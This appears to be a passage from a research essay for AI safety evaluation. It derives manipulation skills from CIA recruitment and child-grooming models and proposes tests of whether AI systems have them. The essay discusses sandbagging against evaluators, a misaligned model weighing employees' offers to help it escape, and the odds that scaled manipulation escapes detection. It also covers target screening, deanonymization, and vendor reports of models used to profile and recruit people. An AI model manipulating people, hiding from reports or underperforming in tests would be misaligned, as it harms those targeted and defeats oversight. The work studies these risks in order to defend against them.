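In one of the two kinds of transcript, the "child" is an adult decoy. Arett, Weaver and colleagues (2025) analysed 50 such conversations from 2004 to 2016 and found support for an older stage model of online grooming. But a decoy who hopes for a conviction has reason to keep the conversation going, so these exchanges may advance more smoothly than conversations with real children.

Even with decoys, the stages do not always appear. Van Gijn-Grosvenor and Lamb (2021) sorted 101 transcripts into five types of offender. Some worked hard to build rapport, while the "opportunistic-social" type spent little time talking, built very little rapport and did not worry about getting caught. Lorenzo-Dus, Kinzel and Di Cristofaro (2020) found 70 recurring word patterns in 622 conversations and linked each to one or more of the groomer's goals, which suggests that a single message can serve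 the purpose of several stages.

Conversations with real children fit the stages even less well. Kloess, Hamilton-Giachritsis and Beech (2019) studied 22 interactions between five men and children aged 11 to 15. Only two of the men did anything the researchers recognised as grooming. Most of the other three men's interactions had no features of grooming, because the men took a direct approach from the start. Five offenders are too few to show how common this is. Soldino and Seigfried-Spellar (2024) studied 257 cases from Spanish police files and found that suspects who wanted to meet the child in person were more likely to use positive rapport than those who kept to online contact. The amount of trust-building seems to depend on what the offender wants. Porcelli, Anderson and Kloess (2026) reviewed twelve studies of real-world cases and likewise describe the strategies as adaptive and tailored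 to the individual.

No single figure for how quickly contact escalates would mean much, because some offenders first build a relationship with the child while others ask outright. Those who skip the preparation can make a conversation sexual almost as soon as it begins. The Spanish cases averaged about 395 messages each, which two people could exchange in a few days or over months.

Whether grooming requires trust also depends on whether a blunt sexual request counts as grooming. *Why They Speak Up (or Don't)*, a study of adolescents, classified 44.1% as victims of online grooming because they had experienced at least one of the situations in a questionnaire. The study raises the possibility that some had experienced isolated harassment instead, although 83.3% reported more than one situation. Under either definition, some offenders reach their goal without building trust, so a test of whether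 someone can build trust over weeks would miss them.

### Recognising a groomer in advance

The main objection to the model is that researchers inferred its stages in hindsight, from cases that ended in abuse. Before the abuse is known, much of the behaviour looks like that of a good coach or a fond uncle. If the stages can be identified only afterwards, they may reflect how people recount grooming more than how it works.

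*Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016) tested whether people can recognise the stages of grooming without hindsight. It gave 393 students a one-page story about John, a teacher who coaches a boys' baseball team, and an eight-year-old player. One version contained behaviour from the first four stages, four versions contained a single stage each, and one contained none. The students rated from 0 to 100 how likely various statements about John were to be true. The average rating for the statement that he was a child molester was 17 for the story with all four stages and 13 for the story with none, which was not a statistically significant difference. The single-stage stories did not make students significantly more likely to identify him as a molester either.

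The readers may have noticed a little more than this suggests. When asked whether John would go on to abuse Robbie, their average rating was 18 with every stage present and 8 with none, though even 18 is low. The researchers' test compared all six groups at once, which makes it harder to detect a difference between two of them.

*I Knew It All Along* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016) reports an earlier experiment, with 526 students, that shows how knowing the outcome affects readers' judgment. Its story was similar but included some more noticeable conduct, and readers did react to it. On average, they put the chance that John was a molester at 31 with grooming and 17 without. A third group read the grooming story with an extra paragraph saying that a court had convicted John of molesting 20 children. The researchers asked this group what they would have thought without knowing about the conviction,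 and their average was 61.

This is hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it. Spenard and Cash (2022) later found it again with other stories about adults and children. Readers who knew about the conviction were also more likely to call some of John's behaviour inappropriate. Both groups objected mostly to touching and time alone with children, and seldom to his choice of a vulnerable child or his unusual kindness.

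A low rating was not necessarily a mistake. Most coaches who hug their players are harmless, and a 31% chance that a particular coach is a molester would frighten any parent. The experiment shows that the behaviour left readers unsure, and that knowing the ending made them feel they would have been fairly sure. Similarly, someone grading an AI model's conversations who knows that the user eventually handed over a password could see manipulation in earlier messages that would otherwise seem polite. Graders should therefore not know the outcome, and should also read conversations that ended harmlessly.

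Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2023), who defend the model, made such a comparison in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*. They asked 411 survivors about their abuser, and 502 people with no history of abuse about a man they had spent a lot of time with as children (a relative, a family friend or someone from the community, such as a coach). Survivors reported an average of 13.7 of the 42 behaviours, compared with 6.8 in the other group.

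| Stage | Behaviours on the list | Average reported by survivors | Average reported by people with no history of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim selection | 9 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Access and isolation | 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trust development | 10 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Desensitization | 10 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Maintenance | 8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

This answers part of the objection. Ordinary adults don't do everything that groomers do. The desensitization stage separates the two groups very clearly, though the trust development stage hardly does. Of the survivors, 72% described the man as charming, nice or likeable, but so did 75% of the others. Professionals make a similar distinction. Metcalf, Thompson and colleagues (2026) consulted 99 psychologists and educators, who agreed that every desensitizing behaviour on a list was a warning sign or worth reporting, but said the same of only a little over a quarter of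 the relationship-building behaviours.

Even a strong warning sign leaves a lot of doubt. Of the survivors, 29% said that the man had separated them from friends and family, against 2% of the others, so the behaviour was about 14 times as common in cases of abuse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one man in a hundred in a child's life is an abuser. Among men who isolate a child in this way, the proportion would rise to

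(0.01 × 0.29) / (0.01 × 0.29 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.13

or about one in eight. That is ample reason to look into the matter, but seven out of eight of these men would still be innocent.

The comparison has weaknesses that favour the model. Knowing how the relationship ended may bias survivors' memories, as it biased the students' reading of John. The two groups also answered differently worded questions, and the questions about maintenance make little sense for a man who had nothing to hide. Some of the desensitizing behaviours are already serious misconduct, so noticing them hardly counts as early warning. Jeglic and colleagues accept that only a study following children over time could show which behaviours predict abuse, and they consider such a study nearly impossible for practical and ethical reasons. According to IMPACT, the research magazine of Jeglic's college, John Jay, the team is working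 on a second study that will include abusers other than adult men.

### The people around the target

Case officers mostly try to keep out of sight of a source's family and colleagues, but groomers often make themselves known to the people around a child. The relationship can be public and even popular, as long as its purpose stays hidden. Winters and colleagues describe how groomers try to win parents' trust to get closer to the child and to make being reported less likely, and how they seek respected positions in communities and institutions for the same reasons.

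In the comparison by Jeglic and colleagues, 25% of survivors said that the abuser had used their family to get access to them, while 8% of the comparison group said something similar about the man they described. Winters and Jeglic (2024) examined 156 files on volunteers whom the Boy Scouts of America had expelled on suspicion of abuse between the 1960s and the 1990s. The most common grooming behaviours were ways of gaining access to children and isolating them, which an organisation for children can make easy. Steely Smith and ten-Bensel (2024) studied 50 women convicted of sexual offences against children and found that they groomed the child and the surrounding people at the same time, so gaining access is not necessarily a separate step.

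A groomer has to satisfy several people who know different things, talk to one another and have different reasons for concern, which takes a different skill from befriending one person. A chatbot that talks to a single user would not necessarily need this skill, but a workplace assistant that a whole team uses might, because an employee who grew uneasy could easily ask a colleague whether it had said odd things to them too.

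### Securing silence

Fear of prison helps keep a source quiet, but a child who has experienced abuse has committed no crime, and telling someone may be the only way to end it. The grooming model therefore has a separate stage for keeping the child silent, while the CIA's cycle includes silence as part of handling.

Abusers do not always have to ask for silence. In the study by Jeglic and colleagues, 44% of survivors said the abuser had told them not to tell anyone, and 32% said he had encouraged secrets, so roughly a quarter or more recalled neither. Katz and Field (2022) analysed interviews with 29 children aged 8 to 14 whose parents had abused them. The children understood, without being told, that they were supposed to keep the abuse secret.

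Much of the silence also comes from other people. McElvaney (2019) describes a 52-year-old man whose bond with his abuser and the behaviour of people around him had helped keep the abuse secret for decades. This is only one case, but Thorpe, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from interviews with 33 professionals in Ireland, who blamed late reporting on shame, distrust of the authorities and confusion about where to turn, among other things. An abuser can benefit from all of these without doing anything to create them. An adult whom a chatbot has talked into something foolish may feel a similar embarrassment, which a safety team would not detect by searching the logs for requests to keep quiet.

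## From stages to a list of testable skills

To test for this kind of influence, a safety team has to know which skills it requires. The team can only infer these skills from the CIA's cycle and the grooming model, because both divide a relationship into stages, and one stage can require several skills. An officer who spends a year developing a source needs tact, a good memory, and the ability to notice when the source starts to worry.

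One way to derive skills from the stages is to ask what each stage must achieve before the next can begin. By the end of spotting, for example, the officer must have identified someone with the right access, so the skill is choosing a target. Asking this question of both models gives eight skills.

| Skill | Step in the recruitment cycle | Stage in the grooming model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Spotting | Victim selection |
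| Reading motives and weaknesses | Assessment | Victim selection |
| Gaining access under a believable identity | Developing, behind a cover story | Gaining access and isolation |
| Building rapport | Developing | Trust development |
| Incremental commitment | Developing, through a first small task | Desensitization |
| Making the pitch | Recruitment | None |
| Handling | Handling and training; handover or ending | Maintenance after abuse |
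| Keeping the matter hidden from others | Part of handling | Isolation; maintenance |

The columns do not match perfectly. The grooming model has no pitch, since a groomer who shifts a child's sense of what is normal may never make an explicit request. The CIA's cycle has no separate step for gaining access. CIA officers rely on cover stories, and Burkett says most of these give them an air of authority as officials or successful businesspeople. A coach who grooms a player uses his real name and hides only his purpose, so a "believable identity" can be a true one. The CIA's cycle also has nothing as drastic as cutting a child off from family, although Burkett wants the source to see the officer as one of the few people, perhaps the only one, who understands them.

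Two further skills apply across all the stages. One is planning over weeks, without which the other eight would produce only unconnected conversations. The other is noticing and calming suspicion, which can arise at any point. Accounts of online grooming show this second skill more clearly than the CIA's cycle does. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* describes a step in which the groomer asks about the child's surroundings to find out whether adults are watching, and starts trying to gain the child's trust only when the risk seems low. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* also describes a check for obstacles before the groomer turns to secrecy.

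Researchers have begun to include both skills in tests of AI systems. *HRGuard* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 dialogues about manipulation in relationships, draws on scenarios that involve repeated contact, persistent memory and managing suspicion. Half the dialogues take the attacker's side and half the victim's. Each has only five turns, and on the attacker's side the requests for help become increasingly practical. The dialogues can show whether a safeguard recognises a harmful request, but not whether a model could follow a plan for a month.

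Planning has parts that can fail separately. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes long-term planning (producing a long sequence of actions), strategic reasoning (comparing plans and predicting how others will respond) and goal-directedness (staying with the chosen plan while adapting it). A model could write a good three-month plan and lose track of it in the second week, so a good written plan is weak evidence that the model can carry it out.

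### A test for each skill

Evaluators can test all ten skills on fictional records or consenting adults, using harmless requests in place of harmful ones. The tests below are suggestions. Each needs a comparison, such as an experienced person's score on the same task, to show whether a score is high.

| Skill | The model succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | it picks out the people with the right access from fictional staff records and drops the unsuitable ones |
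| Reading motives and weaknesses | its description of a participant matches what the participant told the researchers in private |
| Gaining access under a believable identity | participants who know that some partners are impostors keep talking to it and fail to identify it |
| Building rapport | participants return without being paid to, and confide more than they do to an ordinary chatbot |
| Incremental commitment | more participants agree to a large request after smaller ones than when it comes first |
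| Making the pitch | participants accept a costly request more often than when a standard form makes it, and those who refuse stay in touch |
| Handling | participants keep up a dull task for weeks, follow instructions closely and admit their mistakes |
| Keeping the matter hidden from others | participants' teammates, whose job is to spot anything odd, notice nothing |
| Planning over weeks | its actions in the last week still serve the goal set in the first, although circumstances changed midway |
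| Noticing and calming suspicion | it detects doubts that participants report privately, and those doubts then fade |

A list like this is useful only if each skill shows up in conduct that an outsider can check, such as someone returning without payment. "Charm" does not meet that standard. The handling test borrows from Burkett's questions about a source's conduct. Evaluators should set the criteria in advance to avoid hindsight bias.

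Each skill must also be testable without the others. Otherwise a model that is bad at making friends would never reach the handling test, and evaluators might conclude that it could not handle anyone. They can avoid this by supplying what the earlier stages would have produced. To test handling, a researcher could build a relationship with a participant and then pass it to the model with full notes. This mirrors real espionage, where case officers take over their colleagues' sources in the same way.

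Separate tests matter because results from one kind of manipulation may not carry over to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including bargaining, sales and sorting an inbox, and varied the framing, incentives and difficulty. Models took misleading actions or misrepresented future ones more often when they stood to gain or when the user seemed to permit it. For claims that distorted the facts, task difficulty mattered most. These results concern how readily models manipulate rather than how well, but they also matter for measuring ability, because a model with no incentive to manipulate in a test might make little effort and look incapable.

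### Few skills are necessary on every route

A skill is helpful if it improves the odds but is not necessary. The next table marks the ten skills for three routes: patiently cultivating an insider, accepting a volunteer who already has access and will supply material for years, and paying a stranger to do one thing.

| Skill | Cultivated insider | Long-term volunteer | Stranger paid once |
|---|---|---|---|
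| Choosing a target | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reading motives and weaknesses | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| Gaining access under a believable identity | Needed | Not needed | Helpful |
| Building rapport | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |
| Incremental commitment | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Making the pitch | Needed | Helpful | Needed |
| Handling | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
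| Keeping the matter hidden from others | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| Planning over weeks | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Noticing and calming suspicion | Needed | Helpful | Not needed |

Several of these marks are debatable. For example, a client who pays well for consulting reports might win over an insider with very little rapport. But no plausible set of marks makes many skills necessary on all three routes, and in the table no skill is. Reading motives and weaknesses, making the pitch, and keeping the matter hidden come closest, since each is needed on two routes and helpful on the other. Hiring a stranger requires only the pitch, which may be just an advertisement with a price, and almost any language model can write that. Failure at the other nine skills would therefore not rule out that route.

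Handling volunteers does require one difficult skill, judging whether they are sincere. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026) that many of the most valuable sources first made contact by walking in, but that most people who walk in are disturbed, lying, of no use, or sent by the other side as a trap. A misaligned model would have a similar problem with an employee who offered to help it escape its restrictions, because the offer might be a test by the company's safety team. The model would often have to judge from text alone.

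An inability argument can still rely on a different failure for each route. A model acting alone that could not keep to a plan for weeks would fail on the first two routes in the table, and if it also had no way to pay anyone, it would fail on the third. The ten skills do not include money or access to a large audience, which are resources more than abilities, but evaluators would have to check for both.

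Even this combination does not cover an employee who already wants to help and needs to act only once. The model would need almost none of the ten skills with such a person, so tests of its abilities cannot rule out this case. The company would have to limit what any one employee can do.

The skills needed depend on the harm, so a safety case should specify the harm before listing any skill as necessary. Paying strangers can get a warehouse burned down, but it would not get someone in a ministry to pass on documents for years.

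### Two other ways to divide the problem

Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into underlying mental abilities instead of steps in a relationship. They name three that a model would need in order to manipulate employees:

- Situational awareness is the model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as who in the company has which privileges and where its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) are stored.
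- Strategic planning is the ability to form a plan, adapt it after setbacks and pursue it across separate copies of the model that may share no memory.
- Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel, and to predict how they will behave as a result.

In their framework, each ability needs its own benchmarks, and a score below a threshold set in advance supports the claim that an attack would fail. They want cautious thresholds because a developer may later give the model new tools or more training. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short exchange.

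Dassanayake and colleagues call this an indirect inability argument and consider it weaker than a direct one, in which the model attempts whole manipulation attacks in a realistic setting and fails. The indirect argument works only if the list of abilities covers every way the model could attack, and an argument based on the ten skills has the same limitation.

Direct arguments have a practical problem that the paper's own example brings out. It suggests requiring 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeds, evaluators would need *n* independent attempts such that

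0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

which gives *n* ≈ 4,600. If each attempt were a three-month relationship with a different person, one task would take about 1,150 years of relationships. Evaluators could run them in parallel, but no company is likely to recruit thousands of people for a single test. For manipulation over months, then, they will probably have to rely heavily on indirect arguments, however much they would prefer direct ones.

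The three abilities have an advantage over a list of steps, because a manipulation method that no human has used might still require planning or some understanding of people. But they are less directly tied to the outcome. An evaluator can't use a low score on stories about who believes what to estimate how often a real employee would hand over a password. Dassanayake and colleagues also call theory of mind essential for manipulation attacks. That is plausible for a long relationship, but much less so when a manipulator crudely approaches many people and waits for one to respond.

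Testing a model against any list of abilities also assumes that the model is trying. A misaligned model might deliberately underperform to avoid new restrictions, which is called sandbagging. This is especially awkward when testing for manipulation, because fooling the evaluators would itself be manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest varying the setting and the signs of monitoring to see whether the model does better when it appears to be unwatched. Evaluators can also add random noise to the model's weights, which should gradually worsen the performance of a model that lacks an ability but sometimes improves the performance of one that is hiding it.

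In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) argues that research on AI-enabled fraud has described what attackers can do but neglected how victims decide. Ashraf proposes a chain of eight stages: reconnaissance, reconstruction of a persona, synthesis of an identity, orchestration of channels, activation of psychological triggers, compression of the decision, extraction of compliance, and leverage afterwards. The model case is a fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024, in which an employee joined a video conference with pre-recorded deepfakes of several familiar colleagues and authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (roughly US$25.6 million).

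The most original stage is decision compression, which reduces the victim's time and opportunity to check a request. In the Hong Kong case, leaving a confidential call to verify who was on it would have seemed unprofessional. Recruiters and groomers, by contrast, usually give the target plenty of time to check, but by the time the important request comes, the target may no longer want to. A list of skills based only on Ashraf's chain would therefore miss rapport, and one based only on recruitment and grooming might miss the skills needed for fraud that is over within an afternoon.

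The difference also affects which defences work. Ashraf recommends a pause of at least five minutes before any high-value action, verification through a separate channel, and approval by two people who each check the request independently. A five-minute pause would do little to protect someone who has trusted the manipulator for three months. Approval by a second person should still help, because the manipulator would have to win over that person too.

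Ashraf's chain is one author's proposal, and no experiment has tested it. Ashraf has applied the accompanying system for coding incidents only to the Hong Kong case. Ashraf describes the time to decide in that case as both "compressed" and "same-day", which the system defines as separate categories. The chain is more useful for examining what stops a victim from checking than as evidence of how fraud usually unfolds.

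### How practitioners would divide the work

The Special Competitive Studies Project has also considered which parts of the recruitment cycle AI could take over. Its 2025 report drew on open sources and workshops with former intelligence officers, lawyers and people from the AI industry. It proposes that AI would search large amounts of data for possible sources, profile them, and start and sustain conversations with them. After recruitment, AI would give the source security advice and warn the officer about signs of stress. A case officer would build the deepest relationships, and a person would have to approve the final choice of target, the decision to recruit and any dangerous task.

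The report illustrates this with a story written by a language model and set in 2028. In the story, an AI system notices a discontented researcher in a foreign ministry and talks to them online for a week under a false identity. Once the researcher offers a secure way to stay in touch, a human officer takes over and arranges a meeting.

The report contradicts itself about trust. Its summary says that AI can hold long conversations with targets "to build rapport and trust", but also lists the ability to build trust among the "qualities that algorithms cannot replicate". Later, it says an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to persuade someone to betray their country, then a few pages on describes an AI making small talk for months until trust is established. The recommendations suggest a way to reconcile these claims by assigning "initial development" to AI and "deep personal trust" to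 people. Perhaps AI can earn enough trust to keep a conversation going but not enough for someone to risk prison. The report offers no trials that would show whether this limit exists or where it lies.

SCSP's division of labour also does not show which tasks AI is unable to do. The report recommends human approval of recruitments mainly so that somebody is legally and morally responsible for a decision that could lead to a death. That rule would not bind a misaligned model or a criminal. The prediction that building deep trust will always require people is a claim about what AI can do, but it rests on the judgement of people who know the profession.

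Mulligan sees a smaller role for AI in the relationship itself. An officer preparing for a meeting could ask a model which topics to avoid and which objections to expect, as officers now consult colleagues. AI could also help check sources. Mulligan cites a laboratory system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy, though it would surely do worse in the field. An AI could handle first contact with people who walk in, so that officers don't have to risk a trap. In nearly all these uses, a human officer still runs the relationship.

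Mulligan accepts that machines already rival people at persuasion in some limited settings. The article is about what intelligence services should do and makes few claims about what they do now. Neither the article nor the SCSP report can therefore show that a model has any of the ten skills. They are better evidence of how experienced people would combine a model with a human, which is the arrangement that matters for misuse.

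Mulligan also describes how a source could deceive a case officer by selling intelligence invented with a model, complete with plausible colleagues and documents. Few people can keep up such a story for long without help. This affects two of the skills. A model can supply much of the consistency that a false identity requires, and anyone handling people from a distance, including an AI, will find it harder to check whether they did what they say they did.

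### Where the human model fits an AI badly

A case officer has to find a reason to meet a target and then wait for them to open up, whereas an AI assistant's users come to it, often with a problem they have told nobody else about. Dassanayake and colleagues note that a model could learn personal information through routine interactions and use it to manipulate more effectively. Ordinary use of the product therefore already provides much of the access and knowledge of motives that a case officer has to work for. The assistant also does not need a false identity, because its users know what it is and chose to talk to it.

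The same arrangement limits the assistant. If it can only reply to messages, it cannot pursue a person who has stopped writing, and it must choose its targets from the people who use it. To do that, it has to recognise which of them could do what it wants. Users may also know that the company can read their conversations, whereas a source expects a case officer to keep the relationship secret.

An AI can also hold many conversations at once. SCSP imagines one system developing hundreds of possible sources at the same time, and this weakens any safety threshold that applies to a single attempt. Suppose a model succeeds with one person in a thousand, right at the limit in Dassanayake and colleagues' example. If it tries 1,000 people and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is

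1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Large numbers also give the model more chances to get caught. Suppose that it approaches people one after another, that one in a hundred reports it, and that the first report puts an end to the whole effort. Its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09

or about one in eleven, however many people it can reach. All these rates are invented, and a model that approached everyone on the same day might succeed before the first report had any effect. Still, the calculation suggests that a model working at scale depends heavily on keeping people from raising the alarm. A developer can make that harder by making it easy to report odd behaviour and by acting on reports quickly.

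Finally, an AI cannot meet anyone in person. Winters and colleagues' model covers only in-person grooming, so its stages of access, isolation and physical desensitization translate poorly to a chatbot. SCSP suggests that a source risking their life may need direct human contact, and that one who discovered they had been dealing with a machine might stop cooperating. Mulligan expects in-person meetings to become more valuable. As deepfakes and personalised persuasion spread, people will have less reason to trust anything they hear through a screen.

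An AI's inability to meet people rules out a harm only if some step must be done in person and the AI cannot hire or persuade someone else to do it. Online grooming does not always lead to a meeting, and the employee in Hong Kong transferred the money after seeing only faces on a screen.

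## Choosing and reading a target

When spotting and assessing potential recruits, case officers judge who has the access that matters and who might be open to an approach. Access mostly follows from a person's job, and people advertise their jobs. Willingness is harder to judge because it depends on debts, grievances and loyalties that people tend to hide, and it can change within a week. An employee who hates the company may be more open to an approach than a contented administrator with every password in the building, but have access to nothing of interest.

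### Profiles from public sources

Language models are good at gathering what people have published about themselves. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tests. In one, AI agents built by Heiding and colleagues searched public information and compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of targets. Phishing emails based on the profiles got clicks about as often as emails written by human experts. In the other, a system built by Du and colleagues inferred personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85 to 92% accuracy.

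Lermen and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could identify people from anonymized online profiles. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from their profiles. The agent, which could search the web, named the right person in 226 cases and a wrong one in 25, and gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

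Another experiment worked in the opposite direction, starting with a LinkedIn profile and looking for the same person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The system found 45% of the 987 people while keeping 99% of its answers correct, whereas an older statistical method found 0.1%. This direction is more useful to a recruiter, who gets evidence for both judgements by linking the two accounts. The LinkedIn profile shows what someone has access to, and the pseudonymous account may show what they say when they think their employer isn't listening.

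However, these accounts were probably easier to identify than most, because people who post their LinkedIn address on a forum are not hiding. Results were much weaker when the researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets by film forum and tried to match them using only the films discussed. At 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its answers were correct, the system matched 2.8% of users. At 90% precision, it matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, so a person who says little under a pseudonym is still hard to find.

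Lermen and colleagues think that models mostly pick up the same clues as a skilled investigator, but far more cheaply. None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell who has access to something, which a job title does not always show.

### Reading a person from what they write

The best evidence that a model can also tell what someone is like concerns the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores matched people's self-ratings at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between self-ratings and ratings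 by others. Averaging several models' scores worked best. The scores also helped predict daily behaviour and mental health.

Other studies have been less encouraging. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) found that most of the methods it tried agreed only to a limited extent with questionnaire scores. Zhu (2025) tested four models on 555 interviews and also concluded that inferring stable traits from natural conversation remains difficult. The type of text may explain part of the difference, since a diary entry can reveal more than an answer to an interviewer's question. Zhu's questionnaire may also have contributed, because it had only ten items, two for each trait, and its imprecise scores limit how closely any model can match them.

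Self-ratings are an imperfect measure because a recruiter may care most about what a person would not admit on a questionnaire. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that Wright and colleagues did not compare the models with the judgements of friends or family.

The larger problem is that the Big Five traits are not motives for betrayal. Someone with any mix of these traits may be in debt, feel passed over for promotion or secretly sympathise with another country. To show that a model can judge who is open to an approach, researchers would have to compare its predictions with what people did when someone approached them, and none of these studies did.

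### Whether a profile helps to persuade

A profile might be useful even if it doesn't show whom to choose, because the persuader could tailor the message to the person. In the largest test, tailoring helped only a little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, across three experiments. In the simplest version of personalisation, the model received the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it. Other versions used training data that also covered nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. Conversations without personalisation moved opinions by 8.5 percentage points on average, and personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method of personalisation added more than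 1 point.

One possible reason is that even without a profile, a model learns about the person during the conversation. The average conversation lasted seven turns, which gave the model several chances to adapt to objections. The experiments therefore measured the value of knowing about the person in advance, not the value of adapting to them.

That explanation does not work for *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which compared single messages. In two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on the place of teachers' own opinions in the classroom. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one tailored to their characteristics and beliefs. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better. The researchers estimate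 that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points. They would have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, so the two results are compatible.

Matz and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect from tailoring. In experiments with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT wrote to suit a psychological profile were significantly more influential than untailored messages. Several differences in study design could explain the larger effect. Matz and colleagues tailored messages to traits such as personality and moral values, and the topics included consumer products and climate action. Most people have weaker opinions about a product than about immigration, so an appealing style may sway them more easily. The experiments also relied partly on people's ratings of the messages, and someone can find a message appealing without changing their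 mind. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters.

Argyle and colleagues warn against reading too much into their result. They suggest that background information that is hard to obtain might have more effect, or that personal knowledge may work by creating a bond between two people. Repeated contact might also change the result. All these possibilities apply to a recruiter, who may know about a target's sick child or unpaid loan and can stay in contact with the target for months.

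These experiments also don't measure the value of choosing whom to approach. The researchers assigned participants to conditions at random, which is the right way to test whether tailoring works on a given group of people, but by design it removes any benefit from picking a different person. If almost everyone would refuse a request and a few would agree, finding one of those few could matter far more than wording the request well.

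### Why most leads would be wrong

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an organisation has 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are open to an approach. A model screens all of them. It flags 90% of those who are open and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

true leads: 0.90 × 10 = 9

false leads: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Only about one lead in 57 is real, even though the screen judges 95% of the staff correctly. False leads outnumber true ones because far more employees are closed to recruitment than open to it. The screen still improves a recruiter's odds about eighteenfold, since picking employees at random would find an open one only once in a thousand attempts.

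Someone has to contact the 509 leads to find out which nine are real. A case officer who spent a month on each would need more than 40 years. A model could write to all of them in an afternoon, which makes a screen usable even when most of its leads are false.

But each false lead is also a potential witness. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a model approaching people one after another, that one in a hundred of the people wrongly approached reports it. The chance that none of the 500 does so is

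0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

so a recruiter who tries to reach all nine will almost certainly be caught. A recruiter who needs only one person, and approaches the leads one by one in random order, has better prospects. The list contains nine people who are open and about five who would report the contact, so the chance of reaching an open person first is

9 / (9 + 5) ≈ 0.64

Without the screen, the chance would be about 0.09, as it was in that example.

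A stricter screen would suit this recruiter better, because a recruiter who needs one source benefits more from avoiding false leads than from finding every true one. If the screen found only four of the ten open employees but wrongly flagged just one in a thousand of the others, the list would have four true leads and ten false ones. Even if the recruiter approached everyone on the list, the chance that anyone would report the contact would probably be only about one in ten.

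Models may come close to such accuracy when linking accounts. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart, their method would still find at least 9% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported would be correct. This estimate is fragile because it requires no more than about one false match per million accounts without a counterpart, and the test included only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the method made no false matches among them, its true error rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000. At that rate, less than 2% of the matches it reported would be correct.

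Judging willingness should be harder still. A few unusual details, such as a small employer, a rare hobby and a particular town, can be enough to identify someone, but thousands of people complain about pay or a bad manager, and most of them would never betray anyone.

Much of the selection therefore has to happen during the follow-up contact. This contact works best when it looks innocent, like the consulting offers on LinkedIn or an AI assistant's everyday conversations, because people who aren't interested then have little to report.

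### Approaches to officials and experts

AI developers have published several cases of people using their models for this kind of work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users posed as staff of a firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting. They had the model draft emails inviting state-level US officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. They also asked it where federal offices and personnel were concentrated and what interested particular people, including Voice of America hosts. In one case, the user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and asked for an email tailored to that person. ChatGPT supplied public information and better English, while the users appear to have chosen the recipients. OpenAI found no evidence of a reply and could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails.

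Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports similar uses of Gemini. A North Korean group that impersonates corporate recruiters looked up technical jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, which is a way to work out who has access. An Iranian group gave the model a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get the person to engage. Another group used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon targeted all of those accounts in a phishing campaign, the clearest link to real attacks. Google had not seen state-backed groups gain any "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. Three months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale application", which suggests that such use had become much more common.

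The model contributed most in a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An operator aligned with the Chinese government wanted information on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then had Claude use them to profile people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from family or disillusionment. Claude also scored how approachable candidates were, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic and translated the replies over several days of recruitment. The operator spoke no Arabic and could hardly have kept up the conversations alone.

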